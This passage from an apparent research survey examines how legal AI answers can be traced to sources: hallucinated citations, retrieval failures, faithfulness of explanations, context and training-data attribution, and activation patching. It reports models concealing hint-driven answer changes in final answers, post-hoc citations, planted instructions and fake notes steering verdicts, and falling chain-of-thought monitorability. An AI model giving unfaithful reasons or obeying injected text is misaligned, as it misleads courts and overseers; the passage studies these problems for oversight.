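| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Generative | 85.6% | 2.1% |

Demir attributes the high rates for generative models to the way developers train and grade them, which can reward guessing but usually doesn't reward admitting uncertainty.

Memory could help here, because a model that remembers what *In re Bernal* decided can recognise that its holding isn't on the list. In the anonymisation study, Demir also measured how often each model could pick the right holding from the citation alone. Across the ten models, those that did better at this tended to pick fewer wrong holdings when the right one was missing (correlation −0.52). This is weak evidence because there were so few models, and more capable models may simply be better at both tasks. Jev doesn't fit the pattern.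 It recognised fewer than half of the holdings but was the most cautious.

### The price of caution

A model that always chose "none" would never cite a wrong case, but it would be useless. Each time it abstained when the right authority was available, a lawyer would have to spend time looking it up.

In Demir's test, Jev picked a holding about 130 fewer times than Gemini on questions with no correct answer. But it chose "none" about 800 more times when the correct holding was listed. Jev also picked more wrong holdings on those questions, so the totals were close, at roughly 960 wrong holdings for Jev and 995 for Gemini. Choosing "none" more often therefore did little to reduce the number of wrong holdings that could reach a court filing.

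Combining two models worked better. Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider gave the same one, and sent the remaining questions to a person. On the questions he set aside for this comparison, wrong holdings fell from 18.4% to 9.4%. Unnecessary reviews, where a person had to check a question even though the correct holding was listed, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

The second check avoids 9.0 wrong holdings per hundred questions and adds 9.7 unnecessary reviews, so it is worthwhile if a wrong holding is more than about 1.08 times as bad as an unnecessary review. Demir knows of no measurement of this ratio for legal research. But courts have fined lawyers for wrong citations, and looking up a case usually takes minutes, so the ratio is probably much higher than 1.08.

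Demir used the lowest available reasoning setting above none. More reasoning might change the results, though he cites earlier work in which training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. A missing authority is also usually harder to notice in practice, because real case files don't include an option saying that they may be incomplete.

### What a search tool does and doesn't fix

Vendors of legal research products try to solve these problems with retrieval from a database of law. Some have claimed that this nearly eliminates hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce.

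In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put 202 legal questions to three products: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. They read the answers themselves and counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. Ask Practical Law AI launched in January 2024 and a first version of the study appeared that May, so the tests date from early 2024.

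The legal research products hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4 without retrieval, so retrieval helped. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and Westlaw's product 42%. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%.

In one error, Lexis+ AI relied on the "undue burden" test for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. It cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real later case that was still valid and described *Casey*. The retrieved document may have misled the model. But *Casey* had been the leading authority for 30 years, so the model very probably remembered the test too, and we can't tell from the answer alone which source the test came from.

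In another question, the user asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. Lexis+ AI named a real case that another judge had decided, which supported the user's mistaken premise that Wilgarten was a real judge.

Magesh and colleagues explain that finding the right legal document is difficult because search programs mostly look for similar text, and two passages with nearly the same words can come from different states or periods. Even when the search finds a special rule that applies, the model may follow the general rule instead because it saw far more text about the general rule in training.

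These products have changed since 2024, so the 17% to 33% can't serve as a current error rate. But newer models haven't clearly solved the problem. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) found no consistent fall in the rate of hallucinated legal citations. According to Demir's summary, the paper covered eight generations of ChatGPT models, and GPT-5.1 did worse than the best GPT-4o release from mid-2024.

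### A statute without its case law

Retrieval may make an answer worse if it finds a statute but misses the court decision that limits it. Murugapandian (2026) tested this with GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and presented the experiment in a conference talk, *Judgement Day*. The test used 239 LegalBench questions on hearsay, trademarks and personal jurisdiction, which is a court's power over a defendant. The models answered the questions once without documents and once with rules retrieved by a search program that he had blocked from returning the controlling precedent.

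Overall accuracy fell from 87% to 78% when the models received the retrieved rules. Almost all of the drop came from the 94 hearsay questions, where accuracy fell from 77% to 56%. Accuracy fell by two points on personal jurisdiction and didn't change on trademarks, where no precedent overrides the definitions. *Reasoning Over Recall*, his blog post about the study, reports a decline in all three areas, which contradicts the figures in the talk.

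Murugapandian argues that the hearsay result occurred because the models used *Crawford v. Washington* from memory when they had no documents, but did not use it once they had the text of Rule 803 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Rule 803 lets courts admit some out-of-court statements, such as those a person makes in the excitement of a startling event. Under *Crawford*, the Constitution can still bar such a statement from a criminal trial if the defendant never had a chance to cross-examine the person who made it.

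That would be a clear case of a document suppressing correct knowledge, but the explanation doesn't fit the questions well. In LegalBench's hearsay task, the model has to decide whether a piece of evidence is hearsay, not whether a court may admit it. An excited statement can be admissible and still be hearsay, and *Crawford* doesn't change that. A model that read Rule 803 and answered "no" because the statement was admissible would be wrong whether or not it remembered *Crawford*.

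The experiment also never gives the models both the rules and the precedent. If accuracy fell in that case too, the missing precedent could not be the cause. Another problem is that the retrieved text wasn't relevant enough to the question in 40% of the 25 wrong hearsay answers Murugapandian checked. He acknowledges that he did no formal statistical testing and that deliberately blocking the precedent creates an artificial worst case.

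The effect of retrieved rules also depended on whether the models were told to reason as textualists, who stick to the wording of the law, purposivists, who look to its aim, or legal realists, who care most about practical results. Retrieved rules reduced accuracy by up to 12.1 points for the textualists and by as little as 3.8 for the realists. An instruction to follow the text closely would keep a model from overriding a correct statute with outdated memory, but it seems to make an incomplete set of rules more harmful.

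*Evaluating Structure-Aware Retrieval and Safety in Statute-Centric Legal QA*, by Chae, Yeom and colleagues, studies fire-safety regulations, where the rules that answer one question are often spread over several linked documents. The researchers report that models often hallucinate when some of those documents are missing. *CaseFacts* (2026) tests whether models can tell if American case law supports, refutes or has overruled a claim. Models were less accurate with unrestricted web search than with no search, which the researchers attribute to unreliable pages that carry no legal authority.

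Models can't reliably supply the missing authority from memory either, so turning search off is not a general solution. *LegalCiteBench* tested 21 models on about 24,000 tasks built from 1,000 American opinions, without giving them any sources. Even the strongest models had great difficulty producing the exact citation and often gave a plausible but wrong one.

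## Can a particular answer be traced to its sources?

Tests on many cases can establish how often a model follows the statute in the prompt, but a landlord who lost can't learn from them what decided his own case. To investigate a single decision, a researcher can read the reasons the model wrote, rerun the decision with parts of the case materials missing, or search the training data for documents that influenced the answer. Each method needs different access to the system.

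### What the model writes about its own answer

Anyone with a model's output can read the reasons it gives. Many recent models write a long working text, called the chain of thought, before a shorter final answer with reasons and citations. Researchers distinguish a plausible explanation, which seems reasonable to a reader, from a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its answer. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) warns that an unfaithful explanation in a legal setting can make a biased or arbitrary decision look principled.

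To test whether an explanation is faithful, a researcher has to know something that influenced the answer, and the easiest way to know is to plant it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases in which the hint had changed the answer. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in only 25% of those cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

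Young then ran a similar experiment on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured that option, another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and another that it came from unauthorised access to the answer key. The models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 runs, excluding those where the hint only reordered the options. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the chain of thought openly relied on the hint in 70% of these runs. The rate was 79% for the hint about the answer key, but only 36% for the one about an earlier conversation.

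He also searched the chain of thought and the final answer separately for words that would reveal the hint, such as "professor". The table shows eight of the models, and each figure is a percentage of the runs in which a hint changed the answer.

| Model | Chain of thought relied openly on the hint | Keywords in chain of thought | Keywords in final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9 | 97.8 | 5.3 |
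| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9 | 93.0 | 0.0 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0 | 89.6 | 1.3 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3 | 97.8 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8 | 95.5 | 72.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1 | 93.8 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3 | 99.3 | 79.9 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7 | 59.5 | 29.8 |

The rates depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgment rate was 75% here and 39% in the Anthropic experiment. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. A second way of classifying the same responses raised the overall rate from 70% to 83%. But the difference between the chain of thought and the final answer is too large for definitions to explain. GPT-OSS-120B usually mentioned the hint in its chain of thought but never in its final answers. Final answers are shorter, so they can be expected to omit some things, but a reader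 who saw only those answers could not have told that the hint had changed them.

The person reviewing a legal decision may well see only the model's final answer. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, recommend that developers give qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers, access to the unsummarised chain of thought. They note that developers have reason to withhold it because competitors could train their own models on it.

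Even full access to a model's reasoning may help less with the newest models. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI found "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in GPT-6 Astra compared with its earlier models, and that Astra can complete many more tasks without any chain of thought. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its predecessors, though it still found the reasoning legible and informative.

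Because the hint experiments put the hints in the prompt, they test only whether a model's reasons leave out something it has just read, not something it remembers, such as the outcome of the case. To test the latter, a researcher could train a model on the outcomes of invented cases, ask it to decide those cases, and check whether its reasons mention the remembered outcome.

Leaving something out doesn't make the rest of an explanation false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced the answer. For example, a model might examine option C more closely because a professor favoured it, then accurately report the argument that led it to choose C.

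*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures whether a model's explanation of one answer helps another model predict the first model's answers to other questions, which is more useful to a reviewer. Explanations from every model in the study improved these predictions, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and those from the best models corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. For example, if a model explains that the landlord was late because 25 is more than 21, we would predict that it will answer "on time" for a payment on day 20. The study suggests that such predictions do better than those made without the explanation. But most of the wrong predictions stayed wrong, so a reviewer should test the explanation by changing the payment date and running the case again.

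### Citations that come after the answer

A citation to the case materials is easier to check than a general explanation, because anyone can look up the passage and see whether it supports the decision. But a correct citation doesn't show that the model used the passage to reach that decision. The model could have decided from memory that a filing was late and then cited the statute because it fits. If the statute in the prompt sets a 21-day limit and the model also remembers 21 days, it will write the same sentence with the same citation whichever source it used.

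A model can answer from memory and then cite a retrieved document that happens to agree. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalisation, and counts a citation as faithful only if the model relied on the cited document. In its experiment on answers written with retrieved documents, the highest rate of unfaithful citations was 57%.

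Moving the citation before the verdict wouldn't solve the problem, because the model's computation may favour one verdict before the model writes any of its reasons.

Training can also teach a model to justify decisions backwards. In *JPO* (2026), a study on predicting judgments in criminal cases, a larger model wrote the reasons used to train a smaller one. The larger model saw both the case and the real judgment, and in early experiments it started from the judgment and argued back to the facts. The researchers then instructed it to reason from the facts to the judgment. Legal experts changed a single decisive fact, such as the quantity of drugs, in 500 test cases. The model trained on the forward reasons correctly changed its prediction much more often than one trained on reasons that started from the judgment.

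In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested whether the authority a model names affects its verdict, using seven open-weight models. In one part, they kept the facts the same but changed which article of the European Convention on Human Rights they asked about. In their example, prison staff read a detainee's medical letters without consent. A model should probably find a violation of Article 8, which protects private life, but not of Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment.

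When the prompt required the models to name the governing authority, they named the right one in 67% to 100% of responses. But changing the authority changed the verdict in only 30% to 77% of the human rights and US Supreme Court cases, depending on the model and dataset.

The gap is less serious than it looks, for two reasons. The question named the article, so a model could name the right authority by repeating the question, and most did so in their opening sentence. The correct verdict can also be the same under both articles, because a state may have violated both or neither. The clearest evidence comes from the part on confidentiality agreements, where Sadhu and colleagues picked out the 12 cases per model in which the two clauses called for different answers. The verdict changed in 50% to 67% of these, so each model wrongly kept the same verdict in four to six of the 12. In some of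 those, the model may have tried to apply the clause but misread it.

Rewording the human rights question without changing its meaning also changed 14% to 23% of the verdicts. A reviewer who runs a case once with each article could therefore mistake ordinary instability for dependence on the article. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) similarly notes that a model's answers and its explanations for them can both vary between runs on the same prompt.

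### Removing one passage at a time

Context attribution measures how much an answer depends on each passage in the prompt by removing passages and running the model again. It does not rely on the model's own account of which sources it used.

The simplest version, leave-one-out, removes one passage at a time. If C is the case materials, Q is the question and R is the model's original answer, the score of passage i is

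log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without i, Q)

A high score means that the answer becomes much less likely without the passage.

Suppose the landlord returned the deposit on day 25. The prompt contains a statute with a 21-day limit, a bank clerk's witness statement that the money arrived on day 25, and the tenant's brief. The model learned a 30-day limit in training but answers "late". The table gives invented probabilities of that answer for every combination of the three documents, first with a brief that only discusses legal costs and then with one that quotes the 21-day limit.

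| Documents in the prompt | "Late", if the brief discusses costs | "Late", if the brief quotes the limit |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 95% | 95% |
| Witness statement and brief | 27% | 95% |
| Statute and brief | 73% | 73% |
| Statute and witness statement | 95% | 95% |
| Statute only | 73% | 73% |
| Witness statement only | 27% | 27% |
| Brief only | 5% | 73% |
| None | 5% | 5% |

If the brief discusses costs, removing the statute lowers the answer's probability from 95% to 27%, which gives the statute a score of log 0.95 − log 0.27, or about 1.26. The witness statement scores about 0.26 and the brief scores zero, so the answer depends mostly on the statute.

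Leave-one-out needs a separate run for every passage, which takes a lot of computation if the passages are single sentences in a long case file. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) seeks to estimate all the scores with fewer runs, and describes earlier attempts that reuse part of the computation or use a substitute model.

### Removing random subsets

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) removes several passages at once at random, giving each an even chance of being left out, and then works out how much each one contributed to the answer. It represents each version of the prompt as a list v, with a one for each passage kept and a zero for each passage removed. If the passages are a statute, a witness statement and a brief, in that order, (1, 0, 1) means that only the witness statement is missing.

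For each list, the model calculates f(v), the probability of its original answer. ContextCite converts it to log-odds:

g(v) = log( f(v) / (1 − f(v)) )

Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, while log-odds can take any value, which suits a model that adds up contributions. In the table, 95% corresponds to log-odds of about 3, 73% to 1, 27% to −1 and 5% to −3. ContextCite then looks for a starting value b and a weight w for each of the d passages that predict these log-odds:

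ĝ(v) = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

It chooses the values that minimise

Σ (g(v) − ĝ(v))² + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

where the sum covers all the random versions. The first part penalises wrong predictions. The second part penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero, which makes the model "sparse". This reflects the researchers' finding that a statement usually depends on only a few of the sentences in a prompt, and it lets the method work with few runs. In one example, 32 random versions were enough for a prompt of 98 sentences.

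With the brief that discusses costs, the best fit (ignoring the penalty) is

ĝ(v) = −3 + 4 × statute + 2 × witness statement + 0 × brief

where each document counts as 1 if present and 0 if missing. With all three, the log-odds are −3 + 4 + 2 = 3, or 95%. Without the statute they are −1, or 27%. The weights rank the documents in the same order as leave-one-out.

In tests with Llama 3 8B and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini on question answering and news summaries, ContextCite with 32 runs predicted how removing parts of the text would affect the answer as well as or better than leave-one-out and several other methods. When a malicious instruction hidden in a document had taken control of the answer, ContextCite ranked it as the most influential passage more than 95% of the time. This could help a court. When Sadhu and colleagues added a fake "registry note" to the case facts, the five models they tested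 gave the verdict it demanded in 73% to 96% of cases. Many of those verdicts would have been the same without the note, though, and a reviewer could identify them by removing it and running the model again.

ContextCite can also score a single sentence of an answer while holding the earlier text fixed. But if the model has already written that the statute allows 21 days, removing the statute from the prompt may hardly affect the next sentence, because the limit is still in the model's own text. To find out what the verdict depends on, the researcher should let the model write new reasons for each version of the prompt.

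### Copies in the file and in the weights

If the brief also quotes the statute's 21-day limit, leave-one-out misses the limit's effect. Removing either document leaves the limit in the other, so the probability stays at 95% and both documents score zero. Removing both lowers the probability to 27%, so a reviewer who relied on leave-one-out would wrongly conclude that the decision had nothing to do with the limit.

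ContextCite does better here because some of its random versions leave out both documents. The best fit to the right-hand column of the table is

ĝ(v) = −2 + 2 × statute + 2 × witness statement + 2 × brief

The statute and the brief now share the weight of 4 that the statute previously had alone. But the weights make the witness statement look as important as the statute, even though the limit still matters more than the date.

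Each further copy halves the weight, because a copy makes a difference only in the versions that leave out all the others. With four copies of the limit, each has a weight of 4/8, or 0.5. With ten, each has a weight of 4/512, or less than 0.01, and the chance that any of 32 random versions leaves out all ten is about 3%. Case files contain a lot of this repetition, since both parties and the lower court usually quote the provision in dispute. A reviewer should therefore treat all passages that state the same point as one source and remove them together.

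The usual tests of attribution methods may underestimate this problem. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined one procedure for building such tests, which discards a question if it can't identify which part of a document the answer came from. Of 145 questions about single pages, this procedure kept 68% of those whose answer appeared once but only 37% of those whose answer appeared more than once.

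The model's memory can have the same effect as another copy of a passage, but deleting text from the prompt doesn't remove that memory. Suppose the model's memory contains a 21-day limit instead of a 30-day one. The model may now answer "late" with 95% probability even if the prompt doesn't contain the limit, so every passage that states the limit scores zero. A low score can therefore mean either that a passage is irrelevant or that its contents were already in the model's memory.

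Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested this in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* by controlling what the models knew. They trained three open-weight models further on a collection of cybersecurity texts. They asked 1,987 questions, each with three passages from that collection and three from a second collection that they had kept out of the training. After the training, the scores from ContextCite and two other removal methods shifted downwards, although the passages were as relevant as before.

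The researchers then used the scores to guess which passages came from the training texts. All four methods they tested did about as well as tossing a coin, with a best result of 52%, so a reviewer can't use these scores to tell which passages the model saw in training. Whether an answer came from memory is a slightly different question, because a model that saw a passage in training can still read and use the copy in the prompt.

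*Cited but Unused* (2026) more directly tested methods for telling whether a claim in an answer came from the prompt or from memory. A method's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen claim of one kind above a randomly chosen claim of the other, so guessing scores 0.5. Leave-one-out scored between 0.54 and 0.67 on six models, and removing all the supplied material scored between 0.62 and 0.75. ContextCite, tested on one model with 64 random versions for each claim, scored 0.51.

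Replacing a passage, as in the tests with altered rules, avoids part of this problem. If the reviewer changes 21 days to 30 throughout the file and the model's answer switches from "late" to "on time", the answer depends on the limit in the file, even if the model would still have answered "late" with the limit removed. Removal tests whether the model needed the passage, while replacement tests whether the passage's content can change the decision.

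### Searching the training data for the same words

Training-data attribution is the attempt to find the training documents that a remembered rule came from, which nothing described so far does. The most direct approach is to search the training data for the wording of the model's answer.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that compares a model's answer with the model's complete training data, which contains trillions of tokens. It works on OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. OLMoTrace starts from the text the model wrote, whereas extraction tests start from a known text and check whether the model can continue it.

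The search relies on a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the training data in the alphabetical order of the text that starts there. Looking up a phrase works like looking up a word in a dictionary, by repeatedly halving the part left to search, so a trillion positions take only about 40 steps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. Split the answer into tokens.
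2. From the start of each word, find the longest stretch of the answer that appears word for word somewhere in the training data.
3. Adjust the ends so that no stretch cuts a word in half.
4. Discard any stretch that lies inside a longer one.

The system then retrieves the documents that contain the remaining stretches and ranks them by how well they match the answer. In an example about the singer Celine Dion, one of the matches is "Her career took off when she won the 1988".

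The search compares the answer with the training data but doesn't examine the model's weights, so it can't measure what caused the answer. A legal decision may match thousands of opinions that contain the same standard wording. It may also match a statute because the model copied the text from the prompt. A reviewer should therefore first set aside any matching text that also appears in the case materials. A verdict like "late" doesn't help either, because the word is too common to identify a source.

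Small changes to the wording can also hide the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did better than a competing method on snippets of seven tokens but much worse on snippets longer than 15, because each new name broke up the match, leaving fragments common to many documents. The same problem would arise if a model repeated the reasoning of a remembered judgment with the present parties' names in it.

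### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate how an answer would change if a training document had counted for slightly more or less during training. Retraining the model without each document would cost far too much, so the estimate uses calculus instead:

influence(z) = −∇log p(A | P)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is the training document, A is the answer and P is the prompt. L(z) is the model's loss on the document, which measures how badly the model predicts the text. ∇ is the gradient, which measures how much a quantity changes when each of the model's weights changes slightly. H describes the curvature of the average loss over all the training data as the weights change.

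In the formula, ∇L(z) gives the change in the weights that would make the model predict the document better or worse. H⁻¹ shrinks that change where the rest of the training data strongly constrains the weights. The gradient of log p(A | P) then measures how much the change would affect the answer's probability.

Suppose a model has only one weight and 100 training documents. Raising the weight lowers the loss on one judgment at a rate of 2, so ∇L(z) is −2. It raises the log-probability of "late" at a rate of 3, and H is 4. The judgment's influence is

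−3 × (1/4) × (−2) = 1.5

The positive result means the judgment made the answer "late" more likely. Each document makes up one hundredth of the average loss, so removing this one would lower the log-probability by about 1.5/100, or 0.015. This would reduce the probability by about 1.5% of its value.

A model with seven billion weights would need an H with 49 quintillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training ended at a point of lowest loss, which is only roughly true of language models. According to *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, work on guaranteeing the accuracy of such estimates has dealt with convex problems, in which the loss has a single valley. Training a language model is not a convex problem. The paper also lists newer methods that calculate how a change in the data would have carried through the whole of training.

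In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis and colleagues used influence functions to compare factual questions with simple mathematical problems. For the factual questions, documents that contained the answer were often among the most influential. For the mathematical problems, the most influential documents tended to demonstrate a procedure, for example by working through the same kind of calculation with other numbers, and usually did not contain the answer.

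If law works in the same way, influence functions could help show whether a model recalled the outcome of a case or worked it out from the law it remembered. The judgment and reports about it should have the most influence on a recalled answer, while many different documents about deadlines and deposits should influence one the model worked out. But legal reasoning depends on particular authorities far more than arithmetic does, so a leading judgment might be highly influential because it taught the model how to apply the rule, even if the model didn't remember who won.

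A training document can also have high influence on an answer even if the model used the case materials. A model uses what it learned in training even to read the statute in the prompt, so some training documents will always rank as the most influential.

Methods for tracing answers to training texts are difficult to check because nobody knows the true source of most answers. *TRAK* (2023) describes a test that uses facts with a known source. Researchers train a model further on short texts and select the questions that it can answer only afterwards. A method does well if it finds the texts that state the relevant fact. This is a reasonable check, but if several texts state or imply the same fact, the model may not have learned it from the one that states it most clearly. Researchers could build a legal version by training a model on invented judgments and then asking it about their outcomes.

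### Reviewing a system from the outside

If a court uses a commercial model whose developer keeps the weights and training data secret, an outside reviewer can't use influence functions, which need both, or OLMoTrace, which needs the training data. The reviewer also can't examine the model's internal activations without the weights. The reviewer can read the model's reasons, but the model may have generated them to fit an answer it had already reached.

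The reviewer's most useful test is to run the case again with changed materials. This requires the complete prompt, including any hidden instructions and the documents a search tool retrieved, and access to the same version of the model with the same settings.

ContextCite in its original form needs the probability of a given answer, which commercial products often don't reveal. For a short verdict, the reviewer can estimate it by running each version many times and counting how often the verdict appears. With 100 runs per version, the margin of error is at most about 10 percentage points. Testing 32 random versions would take 3,200 runs, so the reviewer can save runs by starting with the passages that the model cites and a few important ones that it doesn't.

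A reviewer first runs the original prompt 100 times, because a verdict that appears in only 60 of the runs was partly due to chance. The reviewer then changes one point at a time, in every document that mentions it, and compares the results with those from a rewording that keeps the meaning the same.

In the deposit case, suppose the model answers "late" in 95 of 100 runs with the original prompt and 93 with a reworded one. If that count falls to 10 when the file gives the limit as 30 days, the verdict depends strongly on the limit in the file. If it stays at 92, the model's citation of the statute is no evidence that it based the verdict on the statute. The reviewer still couldn't tell whether the model had remembered a 21-day rule, remembered this particular dispute or simply favoured tenants. Moving the payment to day 10 would help, because a model applying a remembered 21-day rule should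 then answer "on time", while one that remembered the dispute or favoured tenants might still answer "late".

The reviewer can do all this only while the version of the model used for the decision is still available. If the developer has replaced it, new runs test a different system, so the court would need to arrange continued access to that version before it starts using the model.

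## What do a model's internal activations show about the source of its answer?

A researcher who has a model's weights can study how the model computes its answer from a prompt. Rerunning a case with different documents shows only whether the answer changes. Measurements inside the model might also show where a remembered rule and one supplied in the documents interact, and which of them decided the answer.

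### From tokens to scores

A language model represents each token of the prompt as a list of numbers. The list passes through a series of layers, each of which adds to the numbers in it. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations, and unlike the model's weights, they differ from one prompt to the next. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 12 layers and uses 768 numbers for each token.

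Each layer has two parts. The attention block moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the feed-forward block then processes each token's list separately. An attention block contains several attention heads, each of which calculates attention values, the amounts a token should take from each earlier token. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to give every possible next token a score, or logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. If "Google" has a logit two points higher than "Apple", it is e², or about 7.4, times as likely.

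In the deposit case, the statute's 21-day limit can affect the verdict only through attention, because the statute and the verdict appear in different places in the text.

### Present or used

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. Suppose a researcher runs a model on 1,000 case files, half with a 21-day limit and half with a 30-day limit, and records the activations at one layer. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a number, adds up the results and predicts the limit from the total. If the probe predicts correctly for new files, the activations at that layer contain the limit.

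The model may still ignore it. A model that answers "on time" from a remembered 30-day rule has processed the statute too, and the probe can recover the 21 days from its activations all the same. To find out whether the model uses the information, the researcher has to change the activations and see what happens to the answer. The usual method is activation patching. For a deposit returned on day 25, it would work like this:

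1. Run the model on the file with the 21-day limit and save its activations.
2. Run it on the same file with the limit changed to 30 days.
3. During the second run, replace some of the activations with the saved ones.
4. Check whether the answer moves from "on time" to "late".

If replacing some of a model's activations, known as patching, changes its answer, those activations carried something that affects the answer. A textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), credits patching with "definitive causal claims". But *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), which uses patching to study how models reconcile competing sources of meaning in computer code, repeats Heimersheim and Nanda's warning that a successful patch is evidence of a causal contribution under one particular setup and doesn't fully explain the model's algorithm.

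Copying everything in the final token's list after the last layer would always reproduce the first run's answer, because the model calculates its scores from that list, so the result would not show where the answer came from. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, adds that an intervention can succeed through a process the model doesn't normally use. In that case, the researchers have learned how to control the answer but not how the unmodified model reaches it.

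### Apple or Google

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, studied a conflict between memory and prompt in GPT-2 small. A typical prompt was "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model could continue with "Apple", which it had learned in training, or copy "Google" from the prompt. Across 10,000 such prompts, it gave the answer in the prompt 96% of the time.

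The researchers first converted each layer's activations into scores for "Apple" and "Google", as if that layer were the last. In the early layers, the score for "Apple" was highest at the word "iPhone", and the score for "Google" at the word "Google". Later layers moved information about both words to the final token, mostly through the attention blocks.

They then measured how much each of the 144 attention heads raised the score of "Google" relative to "Apple". Several heads favoured "Google", the supplied answer. Two heads in the last two layers favoured "Apple", the remembered answer, and accounted for almost 70% of all the contributions against "Google". Unexpectedly, these two also took their information mainly from the word "Google". They lowered the score of "Google" and did little to raise the score of "Apple".

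Finally, the researchers switched off the two heads, and the share of remembered answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%. When they instead multiplied the attention each head gave to "Google" by five, the share rose from 4% to 50%. This changed only two of the 33,264 attention values in the calculation. In Pythia 6.9B, a larger model, doing the same to three heads raised the share from 30% to 50%.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the study and confirmed most of it, but found a flaw in the data. The original researchers had meant to include only facts that the models knew. When the false statement was removed from the prompts, GPT-2 small gave the true answer as its first choice for only 5,179 of 10,000. It is therefore doubtful that, in nearly half of the tests, the model had a memory of the true answer to compete with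 the false statement.

After removing those prompts, Dotsinski and colleagues also tried a version that ended in a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", instead of repeating the sentence. The table shows how many answers of each kind GPT-2 small gave, with the last column calculated from their totals.

| End of the prompt | Attention of the two heads | Remembered answer | Supplied answer | Neither |
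|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sentence | Unchanged | 304 | 5,794 | 0 |
| Repeated sentence | Multiplied by five | 2,722 | 3,177 | 199 |
| Question | Unchanged | 2,158 | 2,171 | 0 |
| Question | Multiplied by five | 2,751 | 175 | 1,403 |

Rephrasing the sentence as a question shifted the balance between supplied and remembered answers about as much as the intervention did. When the prompt was a question, the intervention removed 1,996 supplied answers but added only 593 remembered ones. Most of the rest became answers that were neither supplied nor remembered. Suppressing the answer in the prompt therefore does not necessarily make the model recall the true one.

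The two heads also mattered less for subjects other than vehicles and electronics, including law and government, where GPT-2 small still gave mostly supplied answers after the intervention. More than half of the prompts were about vehicles or electronics. Many product names in those groups contain the company's name, as "Honda Aviator" does, so a model can complete such a sentence correctly from the prompt without remembering anything.

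Llama 3.1 8B, a much newer model, had no comparable small group of heads. Switching off the one head that strongly promoted the supplied answer, or amplifying the two that most strongly promoted the remembered answer, raised the share of remembered answers only from 15% to 22%. Either the choice between the two answers depends on more of the network, or the method of scoring each layer misses some of the components involved. These results give no reason to expect that a current commercial model has a few "memory heads" that would reveal the source of a judgment.

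### A direction between memory and prompt

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for what determines whether a model answers from memory or from the text it is given, rather than for the heads that carry each answer. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on passages containing a false statement, such as that the capital of France is London, followed by a question and an instruction either to ignore the passage or to rely on it alone. The model passed the France example only if it answered "Paris" when told to ignore the passage and "London" when told to rely on it.

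The two prompts differed only in the instruction, so the researchers could patch activations from one run into the other to find where the instruction took effect. Replacing the output of the attention blocks in layers 12 to 16, at the final token, was enough to switch the answer in either direction. But the supplied answer remained improbable until after layer 24, which suggests that the earlier layers determine which source to use and the later ones retrieve the answer.

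They then searched layer 16 for a single direction that carries the choice. A direction is a list u of numbers, scaled to length 1, with one number for each activation. Multiplying the matching numbers in u and the activations h and adding the results gives u·h, the position of h along that direction. The intervention moves h to a chosen position c and leaves everything at right angles to u as it was:

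h′ = h + (c − u·h)u

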